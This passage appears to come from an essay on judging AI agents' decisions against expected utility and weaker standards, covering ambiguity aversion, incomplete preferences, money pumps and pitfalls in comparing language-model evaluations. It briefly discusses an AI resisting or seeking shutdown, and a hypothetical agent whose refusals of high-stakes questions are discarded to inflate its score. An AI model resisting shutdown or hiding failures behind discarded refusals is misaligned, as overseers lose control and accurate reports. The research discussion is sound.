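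The first system's losses come entirely from patients with between a 9% and a 50% chance of illness, whom it consistently fails to diagnose. Averaging its answers or asking it again wouldn't help these patients. The system loses nothing on them by its own weights, so calling its decisions mistakes assumes that it should have used the hospital's weights.

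## Departures that may not be mistakes

Another hospital could reasonably weigh missed illnesses differently, and an agent could reasonably reject expected-utility maximisation itself. Every consistency measure so far uses that rule, or part of it, as its standard, so an agent that carefully follows a different rule will score badly. We need to know whether the other rule is defensible before we call the agent's departures mistakes.

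### Unknown odds

In one of Ellsberg's thought experiments, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent picks one bet from each menu before someone draws a ball. Prizes are in dollars.

| Menu | Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Red | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| First | Black | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Second | Red or yellow | 100 | 0 | 100 |
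| Second | Black or yellow | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Many people bet on red from the first menu and on black or yellow from the second. For an expected-utility maximiser, the first choice implies that $P(\text{red}) > P(\text{black})$. The second implies that

$$P(\text{black}) + P(\text{yellow}) > P(\text{red}) + P(\text{yellow}),$$

and therefore that $P(\text{black}) > P(\text{red})$. No probabilities satisfy both conditions, whatever the agent's utility for 100 dollars, as long as it is better than nothing. The yellow column is the same for both bets in each menu, so the choices violate the sure-thing principle.

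They make sense as a dislike of unknown odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Red wins with a probability of exactly 1/3, while black could have any probability from 0 to 2/3. Black or yellow wins with a probability of exactly 2/3, while red or yellow could have any probability from 1/3 to 1. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out a theory of such choices called maxmin expected utility. The agent has a set $C$ of probability functions instead of a single one, and judges each option by the lowest expected utility that any of them gives it:

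$$U(f) = \min_{P \in C} \sum_s P(s)\, u(f(s)).$$

Let the utility of winning 100 dollars be 1 and that of winning nothing be 0. If the agent considers every mix of black and yellow possible, red scores 1/3, black 0, red or yellow 1/3, and black or yellow 2/3, so the agent makes the usual choices. A less cautious agent that puts the probability of black between 1/4 and 5/12 makes the same choices, because its scores for the four bets, in the same order, are 0.33, 0.25, 0.58 and 0.67.

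One defence of maxmin is that the agent has no information favouring one mix of black and yellow over another, so using a single probability would imply more knowledge than it has. The main difficulty arises when the agent learns something. Suppose it has bet on black or yellow and then learns that the ball isn't yellow. If it updates every probability function in its set, black now has a probability between 0 and 2/3 and red has one between 1/3 and 1, so it will pay a penny to exchange its ticket for one on red. But if it had bet on red or yellow in the first place, it would now have the ticket on red without having paid the penny. The agent can avoid this by sticking to its original plan, but it then keeps a ticket it likes less than one it could have.

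An agent can also hide its ambiguity aversion by hedging. If it bets on black in one question and yellow in another, and the tester pays out on one of the two at random, it has exactly a 1/3 chance of winning. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which paying people this way roughly halved their measured ambiguity aversion.

Maxmin is only one way to use a set of probabilities. Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, describe two others. Under a rule from Truman Bewley, an agent finds $f$ at least as good as $g$ only if every probability function in the set agrees:

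$$f \succeq g \quad \text{exactly when} \quad \min_{P \in C} \left[ EU_P(f) - EU_P(g) \right] \ge 0.$$

An agent with "justifiable" preferences uses the maximum instead of the minimum, so the agreement of one probability function is enough.

Because every mix of black and yellow is possible, the Bewley agent can't rank red against black, which violates completeness. The justifiable agent can rank any two bets but violates transitivity. It finds a guaranteed payment with utility 0.1 at least as good as the bet on black, because black might have no chance of winning. It finds the bet on black at least as good as a guaranteed payment with utility 0.5, because black might have a 2/3 chance. But it doesn't find the first payment at least as good as the second. A tester who scores each axiom separately could conclude that the maxmin, Bewley and justifiable agents have unrelated faults, even though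 all three have the same uncertainty about the urn.

### Options an agent can't rank

The economist Robert Aumann argued in 1962 that completeness is hard to accept even as an ideal. *There are no coherence theorems*, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, explains how being unable to rank two options differs from being indifferent between them. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. If it is indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg will make it prefer the egg. If it still has no preference after the dollar is added, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

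Isaac Levi used gaps of this kind to explain the Allais choices without giving up independence. Set the utility of 5 million dollars to 1 and that of nothing to 0, and suppose the agent puts the utility of 1 million somewhere between 0.85 and 0.95 without settling on a value. In both menus, the expected utility of the option more likely to win a prize is then somewhere between 0.0065 lower and 0.0045 higher than that of the other option. Neither option is clearly better, so the agent may take either. Levi allowed it to decide by comparing the worst possible outcomes. This favours the certain million in the first menu. In the second, both options could yield nothing, so the agent is free to take the chance of 5 million.

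Levi's theory also permits the usual choices from Ellsberg's urn. Red is the better bet under some of the possible probabilities and black is better under others, so both are admissible, and an agent that decides between them by the worst case picks red. The same reasoning allows the bet on black or yellow from the second menu.

Levi's rule and maxmin give different results for some larger menus. Suppose an agent can bet on black, bet on yellow or take a guaranteed payment with a utility of 0.3. Maxmin scores these options 0, 0 and 0.3, so it selects the payment. But the probabilities of black and yellow add up to 2/3, so at least one of the two bets always has an expected utility of 1/3 or more. The payment is therefore never the best option, so Levi's rule excludes it. If the only alternative were the bet on black, Levi's rule would permit the payment, because the probability of black might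 be below 0.3.

Helzner regards maxmin as a plausible standard of good decisions, and alpha could in principle measure how closely an agent follows it. Alpha can't do the same for Levi's theory, because the softmax rule needs a single number for each option. If we replaced expected utility with prospect theory, which describes how people choose, alpha would measure how closely an agent's choices resemble people's rather than the quality of its decisions.

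### Can gaps be exploited?

Thornley argues that no theorem shows that an agent must either maximise expected utility or choose strategies that leave it worse off by its own standards, though many writers on AI safety have held otherwise, including on Arbital. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage aren't about losses, and the Dutch book theorems concern probabilities rather than preferences. The complete class theorem does concern strategies that leave an agent worse off, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

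An agent with a gap between the egg and the album might still be vulnerable to a money pump. It might exchange the egg and a dollar for the album, then exchange the album for the egg alone, and so lose a dollar. Thornley points out that it need not make the second exchange. It could keep the album by following a policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. This policy never requires it to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can predict its own choices. This also matters for the other axioms, because Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for them assume completeness.

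In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell reply that an agent with gaps in its preferences can still do worse than it needs to. Suppose an agent judges trades by two utility functions and refuses any trade that lowers either one. It will be offered one of two trades, with equal probability. One changes the two utilities by +3 and −1, and the other by −1 and +3. The agent would refuse either trade, but if it committed in advance to accepting whichever it was offered, it would expect to gain 1 on each scale. However, the example assumes that the agent turns down every trade it doesn't clearly prefer. An agent willing to take either option when it prefers neither could accept either trade without changing its preferences.

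Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* presents theorems on how agents with incomplete preferences can avoid strictly dominated strategies. A commenter on the article objected that the proposed rule fills in the gaps in the agent's preferences at the first step. If so, the agent is safe from exploitation, but from then on it acts as if its preferences were complete.

Some developers might want an agent to have gaps in its preferences, where it prefers neither of two options but doesn't value them exactly equally. An agent with complete preferences will neither resist nor seek shutdown only if it values shutting down and staying on exactly equally, and the slightest change in either outcome would give it a preference. A gap would survive small changes, and Thornley has proposed using such gaps to build AI systems that willingly shut down. A test that counted every gap as a fault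 would penalise these systems for a property their developers intended.

### Detecting gaps in choices

Adding a dollar to the egg can test for a gap, but random choice can produce the same result. If each extra dollar raises an agent's log-odds of picking an option by only 0.04, it will pick the egg and dollar over the album 51% of the time. We can distinguish the two explanations by also offering a choice between the egg and dollar and the egg alone. An agent with a gap but little randomness will nearly always take the extra dollar, while the noisy agent will take it only 51% of the time.

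Economists have developed more general methods. *Identification of Incomplete Preferences* (Beresteanu and Rigotti, 2025) gives each option an upper and a lower utility. It shows that researchers with a suitable instrumental variable can reject the hypothesis that everyone in a population has complete preferences, even from aggregate data, and it applies its methods to the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio. *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2022) proposes measures of how incomplete an agent's preferences are, with separate measures for beliefs and tastes.

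Allowing gaps in preferences also changes how we should judge inconsistent answers. An agent that can't rank two options still has to pick one, and picking the first one listed doesn't go against its preferences. *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects* (2022) argues more generally that some effects of wording may be rational once we drop completeness. Andrews would count conflicts that come only from rewording as violations. The two views can't both apply to the same pair of options, so a tester needs to establish whether the agent has a preference between them before judging the effects of wording.

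Dropping completeness doesn't settle which choices are permissible either. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two boxes contains the egg and which contains the album, and someone then adds a dollar to the left-hand box. That box offers the same chances of the egg and the album as the other, plus a dollar, so it seems the agent should take it. But however the coin landed, the agent has no preference between the two boxes' contents, so either choice seems permissible. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson argue that the agent should take the box with the dollar.

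### Changing needs and costly thinking

The agent that bet on tomorrow's weather may have had a good reason to violate SARSEU, because its first few dollars could be worth more on a rainy day, when it might need the bus. SARSEU assumes that a given sum has the same utility whatever the weather. If we let utility depend on the weather, the agent maximises expected utility exactly.

Letting utility depend on the state removes the violation but makes the agent's beliefs impossible to recover from its choices. The agent might think rain 50% likely and give each of the first three rainy-day dollars a utility of 8, or think rain 80% likely and give each a utility of 5. Probability times utility is 4 in both cases, and we can adjust the other utilities in the same way, so both descriptions predict the same choices. Andrews mentions an extension of the SARSEU approach to state-dependent utility.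 In *The shape of incomplete preferences*, Nau shows that if we drop completeness from a standard set of axioms for subjective expected utility, the preferences correspond to a set of state-dependent expected utilities.

An agent may also depart from expected utility because calculating it costs too much. Herbert Simon made limited computation central to the study of choice in the 1950s, and psychologists now use the term "resource rationality" for making the best use of limited thinking. On this standard, an agent should pick the method of deciding, $m$, that maximises

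$$E[u(m)] - \text{cost}(m),$$

where $E[u(m)]$ is the expected utility of the decisions the method leads to.

A resource-rational agent should make more errors when little is at stake. Suppose an agent picks the better of two hotels 80% of the time after a quick look and 95% of the time after a full comparison, which costs an extra 40 cents. If the better hotel is worth 2 dollars more, the full comparison gains an average of 30 cents, so it isn't worth the cost. It is worth the cost if the better hotel is worth 20 dollars more, because the average gain is then 3 dollars. We can test whether the cost of thinking explains an agent's errors by raising the stakes. If the agent has a better method available and its error rate stays at 20%, the cost of thinking doesn't explain them.

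*Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* suggests that an economy may work well without satisfying independence. People who fear a flood spend money preparing for one, so they have less influence over what the economy produces if no flood comes. A new risk of flooding therefore changes the economy's implied preferences in dry years, which independence forbids. Yet economies can become more effective over time.

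### Any behaviour maximises something

Letting utility depend on the weather amounts to treating three dollars on a wet day and three dollars on a dry day as different outcomes. If we may always divide outcomes more finely, no behaviour counts as a departure. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that we can define utility over the whole history $h$ of what an agent does and what happens:

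$$u(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the agent's behaviour would produce } h, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose an agent keeps paying a penny to swap pizza toppings until it is back to the one it started with. It still maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the sequence of actions it takes and 0 to every other sequence. Shah concluded from this that coherence arguments alone don't show that advanced AI will pursue goals. Grace (2021) disputes that conclusion in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*.

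Some finer descriptions of outcomes are reasonable. In the Allais menus, winning nothing after turning down a certain million may feel much worse than winning nothing in the second menu. Suppose the utilities of 5 million, 1 million and an ordinary zero are 1, 0.8 and 0, and the utility of the regretted zero is −2. In the first menu, the certain million has a utility of 0.8, against an expected utility of 0.792 for the gamble. In the second menu, the 10% chance of 5 million has an expected utility of 0.10, against 0.088 for the 11% chance of 1 million. An expected-utility maximiser with these utilities therefore makes the usual Allais choices.

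This excuses an agent only if the regret is real and worth caring about. The philosopher John Broome proposed treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. If an AI agent invests for a client who will never hear about the forgone million, the two zero payoffs are the same for the client, and a tester can treat them as one outcome. Similarly, a model that always picks the first option maximises a utility function that depends on position, but a customer choosing a hotel has no reason to care where it appears in the list.

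Once we fix what counts as an outcome, it is again possible for an agent to fail a test. In an example from Arbital, Alice starts with eight apples and an orange. She trades eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with an orange and five apples. If she cares only about the fruit, she has lost three apples for nothing, but we can't say that she has lost anything if she enjoys trading.

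*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) imposes a restriction of this kind by considering only values over the state of the world at some final time. Suppose an agent can reach X or Y from each of two starting points, and it goes to X from one and to Y from the other. If it cares only about where it ends up, it can't strictly prefer either destination. But it could be indifferent between them, and any behaviour is consistent with indifference between all outcomes. A useful test must therefore also assume that the agent prefers some outcomes to others, as GARP does by assuming that more is better.

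### Scoring people by weaker standards

We can test the same choices against several standards, rather than only against expected utility or against none. Dembo and colleagues do this with a version of Ellsberg's problem in which an agent buys tokens that each pay out in one of three states. State 2 has a probability of 1/3, and states 1 and 3 have unknown probabilities that sum to 2/3.

| Purchase | Price of a token in states 1, 2, 3 | Tokens bought for each state | Cost |
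|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 2, 3 | 20, 30, 10 | 110 |
| Second | 3, 2, 1 | 10, 30, 20 | 110 |

Each bundle would have cost 130 at the other purchase's prices, so the purchases satisfy GARP. In the first purchase, the agent could have saved 10 by swapping its payoffs in states 1 and 2. It must therefore think state 2 is more likely than state 1, so the probability it gives state 1 must be below 1/3. By the same reasoning, the second purchase implies that the probability of state 3 is below 1/3. The probabilities of states 1 and 3 must add up to 2/3, so no single set of probabilities fits both purchases.

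A utility function that gives extra weight to the worse of the two unknown states may fit instead:

$$U(x) = \tfrac23 w\, u(\min\{x_1, x_3\}) + \tfrac13 u(x_2) + \tfrac23 (1-w)\, u(\max\{x_1, x_3\}).$$

When $w$ is 1/2, this is expected utility with equal probabilities. A higher $w$ means more ambiguity aversion, and any value from 1/2 to 1 corresponds to a maxmin agent with some set of probabilities.

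To test such a function, we would seem to need to compare each purchase with infinitely many affordable bundles. Polisson, Quah and Renou showed that a finite grid is enough. Their GRID method (generalized restriction of infinite domains) considers only bundles made up of payoffs that appear in the data, together with 0. In this example the payoffs are 0, 10, 20 and 30, so the only unknowns are four values of $u$. Each affordable bundle on the grid gives one inequality. For instance, the bundle (30, 20, 10) would have cost only 100 at the first prices, so the agent's choice must have had a higher utility:

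$$\tfrac23 (1-w)\, u(20) + \tfrac13 u(30) > \tfrac23 (1-w)\, u(30) + \tfrac13 u(20).$$

The terms for 10 tokens cancel. Since $u(30)$ is greater than $u(20)$, the inequality holds only if $w$ is above 1/2, which rules out expected utility with equal probabilities. Setting $w$ to 3/4 and giving every token the same utility satisfies all the inequalities from both purchases. The inequalities are linear for each value of $w$, so a computer can solve them quickly. If they have no solution, shrinking the budgets gives a score, as in their adapted CCEI.

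Dembo and colleagues applied this method to data from a 2014 experiment in which 154 people each made 50 such purchases. The table shows how many people scored above three thresholds on four standards. All four require an agent never to choose a bet when another available bet offers better chances of high payoffs. The first standard treats the two unknown states alike but lets the agent weigh them differently from one choice to the next. The third treats all three states as equally likely but allows rules other than expected utility.

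| Standard | Above 0.85 | Above 0.90 | Above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing weights on the unknown states | 83.1% | 68.2% | 38.3% |
| Extra weight $w$ on the worse unknown state | 70.8% | 39.6% | 15.6% |
| Equal probabilities, any rule | 66.2% | 44.8% | 22.1% |
| Equal probabilities, expected utility | 53.9% | 28.6% | 14.3% |

None of the 154 people made choices that fit expected utility perfectly, and only 20 satisfied GARP. Ambiguity aversion was mild on average, with the best-fitting $w$ usually just above 1/2. The function with $w$ explained 66 people's choices better than the third standard did, the third standard did better for 69, and the two tied for the other 19. Assuming other probabilities for states 1 and 3 didn't raise the expected-utility scores on average.

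A weaker standard can never lower a score, so the higher scores in the first row aren't by themselves evidence of ambiguity aversion. Dembo and colleagues therefore simulated people who chose at random but scored as well as the real participants on the third standard. Moving to the first standard raised the simulated scores less than the real ones, which suggests that the real departures had a pattern that ambiguity aversion could explain.

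The evidence is less clear after a comparison with 168 people who knew that all three states were equally likely. Their expected-utility scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of the people facing unknown odds, so unknown odds didn't make choices less consistent with expected utility overall. The study didn't apply the first standard to this second group. Applying it would be a more direct check, because ambiguity couldn't explain any improvement in their scores.

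For some individuals, the choice of standard changes the score a great deal.

| How the person chose | Any utility function | Changing weights | Extra weight $w$ | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spent the same amount on each state | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.991 |
| Kept payoffs in the two unknown states nearly equal | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.852 | 0.660 |
| Often equalised payoffs between a known and an unknown state too | 0.934 | 0.848 | 0.848 | 0.750 |

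The first person behaved almost exactly like an expected-utility maximiser with logarithmic utility, so the choice of standard hardly affects the score. The second person scores 0.660 against expected utility, the lowest of the three, but 0.928 against a standard that allows the weights on the unknown states to change. The third scores higher against expected utility, at 0.750, but only 0.848 against the looser standard, because many of this person's departures involve choosing bets with plainly worse chances, which no attitude to unknown odds can explain.

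## Comparing agents that make different errors

One agent may depart from expected-utility maximisation through frequent small errors, while another makes rare but large ones. Which agent looks better depends on whether we measure the frequency of errors or their size. A poorly designed test can also show a difference between agents that choose equally well.

### One set of decisions, three rankings

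Suppose three AI agents face the same 100 decisions, each between two options. The options' expected utilities differ by 0.01 in 40 decisions, by 0.1 in 50, and by 0.5 in the ten with the highest stakes. Agent N flips a coin in the 40 near-ties and gets 20 of them wrong. Agent S has a one-in-five chance of overlooking a danger in each of the ten high-stakes decisions, and gets two of them wrong as a result. Agent P consistently maximises a utility function that differs from the task's, so it picks the wrong option in 30 of the decisions with a gap of 0.1.

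| Agent | Errors | Loss per error | Agreement with the best choices | Lost value | Answers that change if we ask again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 20 | 0.01 | 80% | 0.2 | about 20 |
| S | 2 | 0.5 | 98% | 1.0 | about 3 |
| P | 30 | 0.1 | 70% | 3.0 | 0 |

Agreement ranks the agents S, N, P, because it counts every error equally. Lost value, the expected utility each agent forgoes as measured by the task's utilities, ranks them N, S, P. Consistency ranks P first, because P gives the same answers every time. S comes second if we count contradictions, and N does if we measure their size. The CCEI and the money pump index ranked two shoppers in opposite orders for a similar reason.

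Alpha can rank P highest or lowest, depending on which utilities we use. If we estimate alpha together with each agent's own utilities, as Helzner does, P's alpha is as high as the data allow. If we fix the utilities to those of the task, the best-fitting alphas are about 47 for N, 16 for S and 3.5 for P.

In the insurance example in Helzner's *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2026), three AI systems must decide whether to escalate a claim for specialised review before anyone knows how severe the claim is or whether it will end in court. Agent N resembles the system that wavers in close calls, S the one that neglects unlikely but very expensive outcomes, and P the one whose trade-off differs from the insurer's.

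Labels based on outcomes would miss most of S's errors. Suppose a claim has a 5% chance of leading to a lawsuit that reduces utility by 11, and a review that reduces utility by 0.05 would prevent the lawsuit. Skipping the review lowers expected utility by 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.5. But 19 out of 20 such claims settle without a lawsuit, and in those cases a label based on the outcome would mark S's decision to skip the review as correct.

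P can also look better than it is. In Helzner's hypothetical example, the system with the different trade-off matches the insurer's historical labels at a high rate because the test set consists mostly of routine claims. If only five of our 100 decisions had a gap of 0.1, and P still got 60% of them wrong, it would make the best choice 97% of the time.

### The same decisions, role and information

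A fair comparison uses the same menus for every agent, because an agent tested only on near-ties will look unreliable. It also presents the menus in the same way. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports how often language models took a gamble instead of a sure option. In the condition it labels "single", Kimi K2.5 took the gamble 94% of the time when it had the higher expected value and 10% when it had the lower. Claude Sonnet 4.5's figures were 84% and 11%, so Kimi followed expected value more closely. In the "memory" condition, Kimi's figures were 74% and 26%. A tester who compared those with Claude's figures from the "single" condition would wrongly conclude that Claude followed expected value more closely. Subtracting a fixed amount from every model's score wouldn't correct for this, because GPT-5-nano's choices hardly changed between the two conditions.

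The question format can reverse a ranking even when every model gets the same format. In Wang and colleagues' risk task, Qwen had a higher CCEI than Llama when the models answered one question at a time, but a lower CCEI when all 25 questions came in a single prompt. Each ranking is valid only for its own format. Stakes also matter, since Qwen's CCEI fell as the payoffs increased.

The choice of tasks can also change how agents rank. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models with experiments that psychologists and economists had designed to reveal human biases. Larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers on tasks about preferences, but were often rational on tasks about beliefs. A large model could therefore rank below a small one on a test made up mostly of preference tasks and above it on a test of beliefs.

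The same model can behave so differently in different roles that it looks like several models. *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simulated gambling game in which GPT-4.1 played as a rich, middle-income or poor person. The rich persona had $10,000 and an instruction to preserve wealth, while the poor one had $50 and an instruction to take calculated risks. The poor persona reported a risk-seeking strategy in 85% of rounds and played for 34 times as long as the rich one. Some of this difference follows from the instructions, so it isn't evidence that either persona chose badly. But a customer who compares two companies' agents usually can't see their instructions, and could mistake the effect of different instructions for a difference between the underlying models.

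Unequal information particularly distorts comparisons based on lost value. Suppose two AI agents assess insurance claims, but only one can read the claimant's history. The other will lose more value, as calculated from the best available probabilities, even if it reasons perfectly from the information it has. That figure is useful to an insurer choosing between complete products, but to compare how well the agents decide, we should give them the same information.

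### Order, labels and wording

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, points out that the bias towards a letter or a place in the list differs between models. A fixed order therefore adds a different amount to each model's score.

Suppose two agents would each pick the better option 73% of the time (log-odds of 1) if order had no effect. One agent's bias adds 1 to its log-odds of picking the option listed first, and the other's adds 1 to its log-odds of picking the one listed second. If the tester always lists the better option first, the first agent picks it 88% of the time and the second 50%. If the tester uses both orders equally often, each agent picks the better option 69% of the time on average.

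*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* gives a practical procedure in which the tester presents every pair in both orders equally often, replaces the labels "A" and "B" with randomly chosen letters, and uses four versions of the instructions.

Using both orders makes a comparison fairer, but it can also disguise an agent that ignores the content. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave nine models 18 dilemmas about values, such as trade-offs at work. They collected 40 answers to each dilemma, half in each order, and computed a common index of how decisively a model takes sides:

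$$\text{extremity} = \text{average over dilemmas of } 2\,\left|P - \tfrac12\right|,$$

where $P$ is the share of answers for one side. In one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times, so it took each side exactly half the time and scored 0, as if it were neutral.

To detect whether a model chooses by position, Won and colleagues measured the position-lock fraction, which is the share of dilemmas in which the letter the model chose most often stayed the same after the options changed places. A model indifferent between the options would have a fraction of about 0.34 by chance.

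| Model | Access | Extremity | Position-lock fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Subscription command-line tool | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Direct programming interface | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Reasoning enabled | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Client with a small output budget | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Reasoning enabled | 0.63 | 0.22 |

Opus's extremity score nearly doubled when Won and colleagues accessed the model through different software, with reasoning off both times. Someone who tested one company's model through its app and another's through a programming interface might therefore report a difference in values that comes from the software. The researchers don't treat the scores measured with reasoning on as the models' true values. They recommend publishing the position-lock fraction beside every extremity score, so that readers can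 tell neutrality from a habit of picking one letter.

Wording can also make a comparison unfair, because a model may have seen some questions during training. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared 34 models on original and paraphrased benchmark questions. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, 28 models did worse on the paraphrases, one did better, and the other five had original scores within the range of their paraphrased scores. The study suggests that paraphrasing disrupts memorised answers. If so, a test that uses only the original wording favours the models that memorised most.

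Rewording a question doesn't always change what a model chooses. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a language model rewrote 285 prompts, many of which ask what to deal with first. The 262 rewrites that passed two judges' checks produced no statistically reliable change in how four models chose. These were careful rewrites of new questions, so familiar questions or looser paraphrases could still show large effects. Andrews recommends writing the formal problem first and then describing it in several ways, so that every description has the same payoffs and probabilities.

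### Samples and settings

Giving more answers than another agent can help or harm an agent's score, depending on the measure. Suppose an agent picks the better option 60% of the time. If we ask it a question 25 times and record the majority answer, its chance of getting the question right rises from 60% to about 85%. On a test such as GARP, the agent with fewer answers has the advantage, because a longer test is harder to pass.

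Invalid answers need the same care. Wang and colleagues followed the common practice of discarding them and asking again until they had enough valid ones, but they recommend reporting the proportion of invalid answers. Only four of the 12 published studies they reviewed did so. If S refused all ten high-stakes questions and those refusals were discarded, it would have a perfect score on the other 90.

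Wang and colleagues recommend running each model at its provider's default sampling temperature. The defaults for their four models were 1 for GPT-4o, 0.3 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.6 for Llama and 0.7 for Qwen, so this means comparing models at different temperatures. Setting them all to 0.7 would not make them equally random either, because the effect of temperature depends on how far apart a model's token scores are. Temperatures between 0 and 1 made no difference to the CCEI in Wang and colleagues' budget tasks, but GPT-4o's alpha fell as temperature rose in Helzner's study, so we can't assume that temperature doesn't affect the results.

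The right settings depend on the purpose of the comparison. A company choosing between two products should test each one as it would run it, while a researcher who wants to know why two models differ should hold as much constant as possible. Some settings can't be matched, because DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, returns an empty answer if it has no reasoning budget, so researchers can't compare it with another model with reasoning switched off in both. Stating the temperature and reasoning budget at least lets readers see which kind of comparison it is.

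### How certain a difference is

Even with identical conditions, the difference between two scores may be due to chance. When two agents answer the same questions, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing the difference on each question instead of comparing two averages. If $d_i$ is the difference in lost value on decision $i$, the standard error of the average difference is

$$SE = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad s_d^2 = s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2\,\text{cov}_{12},$$

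where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the two agents' losses and $\text{cov}_{12}$ is their covariance. If both agents tend to lose value on the same questions, the covariance is positive and the comparison becomes more precise.

The results for our three agents are less certain than the table suggests. P lost 2.8 more than N, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.9 to 3.7. S lost 0.8 more than N, but the interval runs from about −0.6 to 2.2, so 100 decisions aren't enough to tell whether S or N loses less. The estimate for S is based on two errors, so one more or one fewer would change its lost value by half.

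We can fix this by testing more of the decisions that matter most. Suppose we give both agents 100 high-stakes decisions instead of ten, and S gets 20 wrong while N gets none wrong. We then scale the result back down, because such decisions make up only a tenth of the original set. The estimated difference is still 0.8, but the interval narrows to between about 0.4 and 1.2. Adding 90 near-ties instead would have barely narrowed the interval.

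Paraphrases and repeated answers don't count as new questions. If we ask each question in $m$ ways, and the answers to different versions have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error is larger than a naive calculation implies by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

If an agent always gives the same answer to all ten paraphrases of a question, the naive standard error is too small by a factor of 3.2. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for comparing evaluations, cites cases in practice where the corrected standard error is more than three times as large as the naive one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) avoids the problem by resampling whole questions, with all their paraphrases, when it estimates uncertainty.

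Comparing many agents creates further false differences, because some gaps will look significant by chance. When *evalci* re-analysed a public leaderboard and corrected for the number of comparisons, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

### Turning several measures into a ranking

One cautious rule ranks one agent above another only if the first is no worse on any measure and better on at least one. Anyone who values all of the measures must accept such a ranking, whatever weights they prefer. But the rule often leaves agents unranked. It can't rank any two of N, S and P on agreement, lost value and consistency, and it couldn't rank most pairs of Buchanan and Foster's models.

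Adding measures makes this worse. If two agents are equally likely to lead on each of $k$ unrelated measures, the chance that one of them leads on all $k$ is $2^{1-k}$, which is 25% for three measures and 3% for six. A negligible difference can also prevent a ranking that nearly everyone would accept. If one agent loses a tenth as much value as the other but agrees with the best choices 97.9% of the time instead of 98%, the rule can't rank it higher. We could ignore differences below some margin, but choosing a margin for each measure brings back much of the judgement the rule was supposed to avoid.

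Weighting errors by the stakes of the intended use always gives an answer. For each type of decision $k$, we multiply how often it will come up, $n_k$, by the agent's error rate, $r_k$, and the average loss per error, $\ell_k$:

$$\text{expected loss} = \sum_k n_k \, r_k \, \ell_k.$$

N errs on 50% of near-ties, S on 20% of high-stakes decisions, and P on 60% of the decisions in between. The table applies these rates to three uses, with 1,000 decisions each.

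| Use | Near-ties | In between | High stakes | N's loss | S's loss | P's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as the test | 400 | 500 | 100 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Small, routine claims | 900 | 99 | 1 | 4.5 | 0.1 | 5.9 |
| Few decisions in between | 900 | 10 | 90 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 0.6 |

Each agent is best for one of the uses. This is the strongest argument for weighting errors by their stakes, because a buyer needs to know which agent will do best at a particular job and cannot learn this from a ranking that ignores the job.

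The main objection is that the weights may be wrong. An insurer may not know how often severe claims occur, and its managers may disagree about how bad they are. The agent can also change the frequencies. If dishonest customers learn which claims S fails to escalate, they will submit more of them, and the figure of one high-stakes claim in 1,000 will no longer hold. Adding up losses also assumes that two losses are twice as bad as one, which isn't true if the second would bankrupt the insurer.

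The third possibility is to publish a profile and let users apply their own weights. In this example, the profile would also help identify a different remedy for each agent. S's owner could send high-stakes decisions to a person, P needs different instructions, and N may not be worth fixing. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) makes a related distinction between failing to maximise a utility function and having the wrong one, and measures the first by a form of lost value. P loses nothing by its own utilities but 3.0 by the task's, so reporting both figures would show that its fault is in its utilities.

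However, a profile doesn't settle which agent a buyer should choose, and if it is long enough, every company can find a measure on which its own agent leads. Profiles are more useful to someone whose decisions differ from the test's if they include error rates and average losses for each type of decision. The losses in the second and third rows of the table can be calculated from those figures, but not from overall agreement, lost value and consistency.

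### Twenty language models and 360 people

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 language models and 360 people in the United States under closely matched conditions. The models included GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, all of which newer models have since replaced. The benchmark was an imaginary agent that always picks the option with the higher expected payoff.

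The choices came from three pairs of gambles, each with a second version that replaced gains with losses. The researchers either stated the probabilities or showed a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs. They presented the options in both orders and asked for either no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a brief mathematical argument. Each model answered the resulting 324 questions ten times at a temperature of 1.

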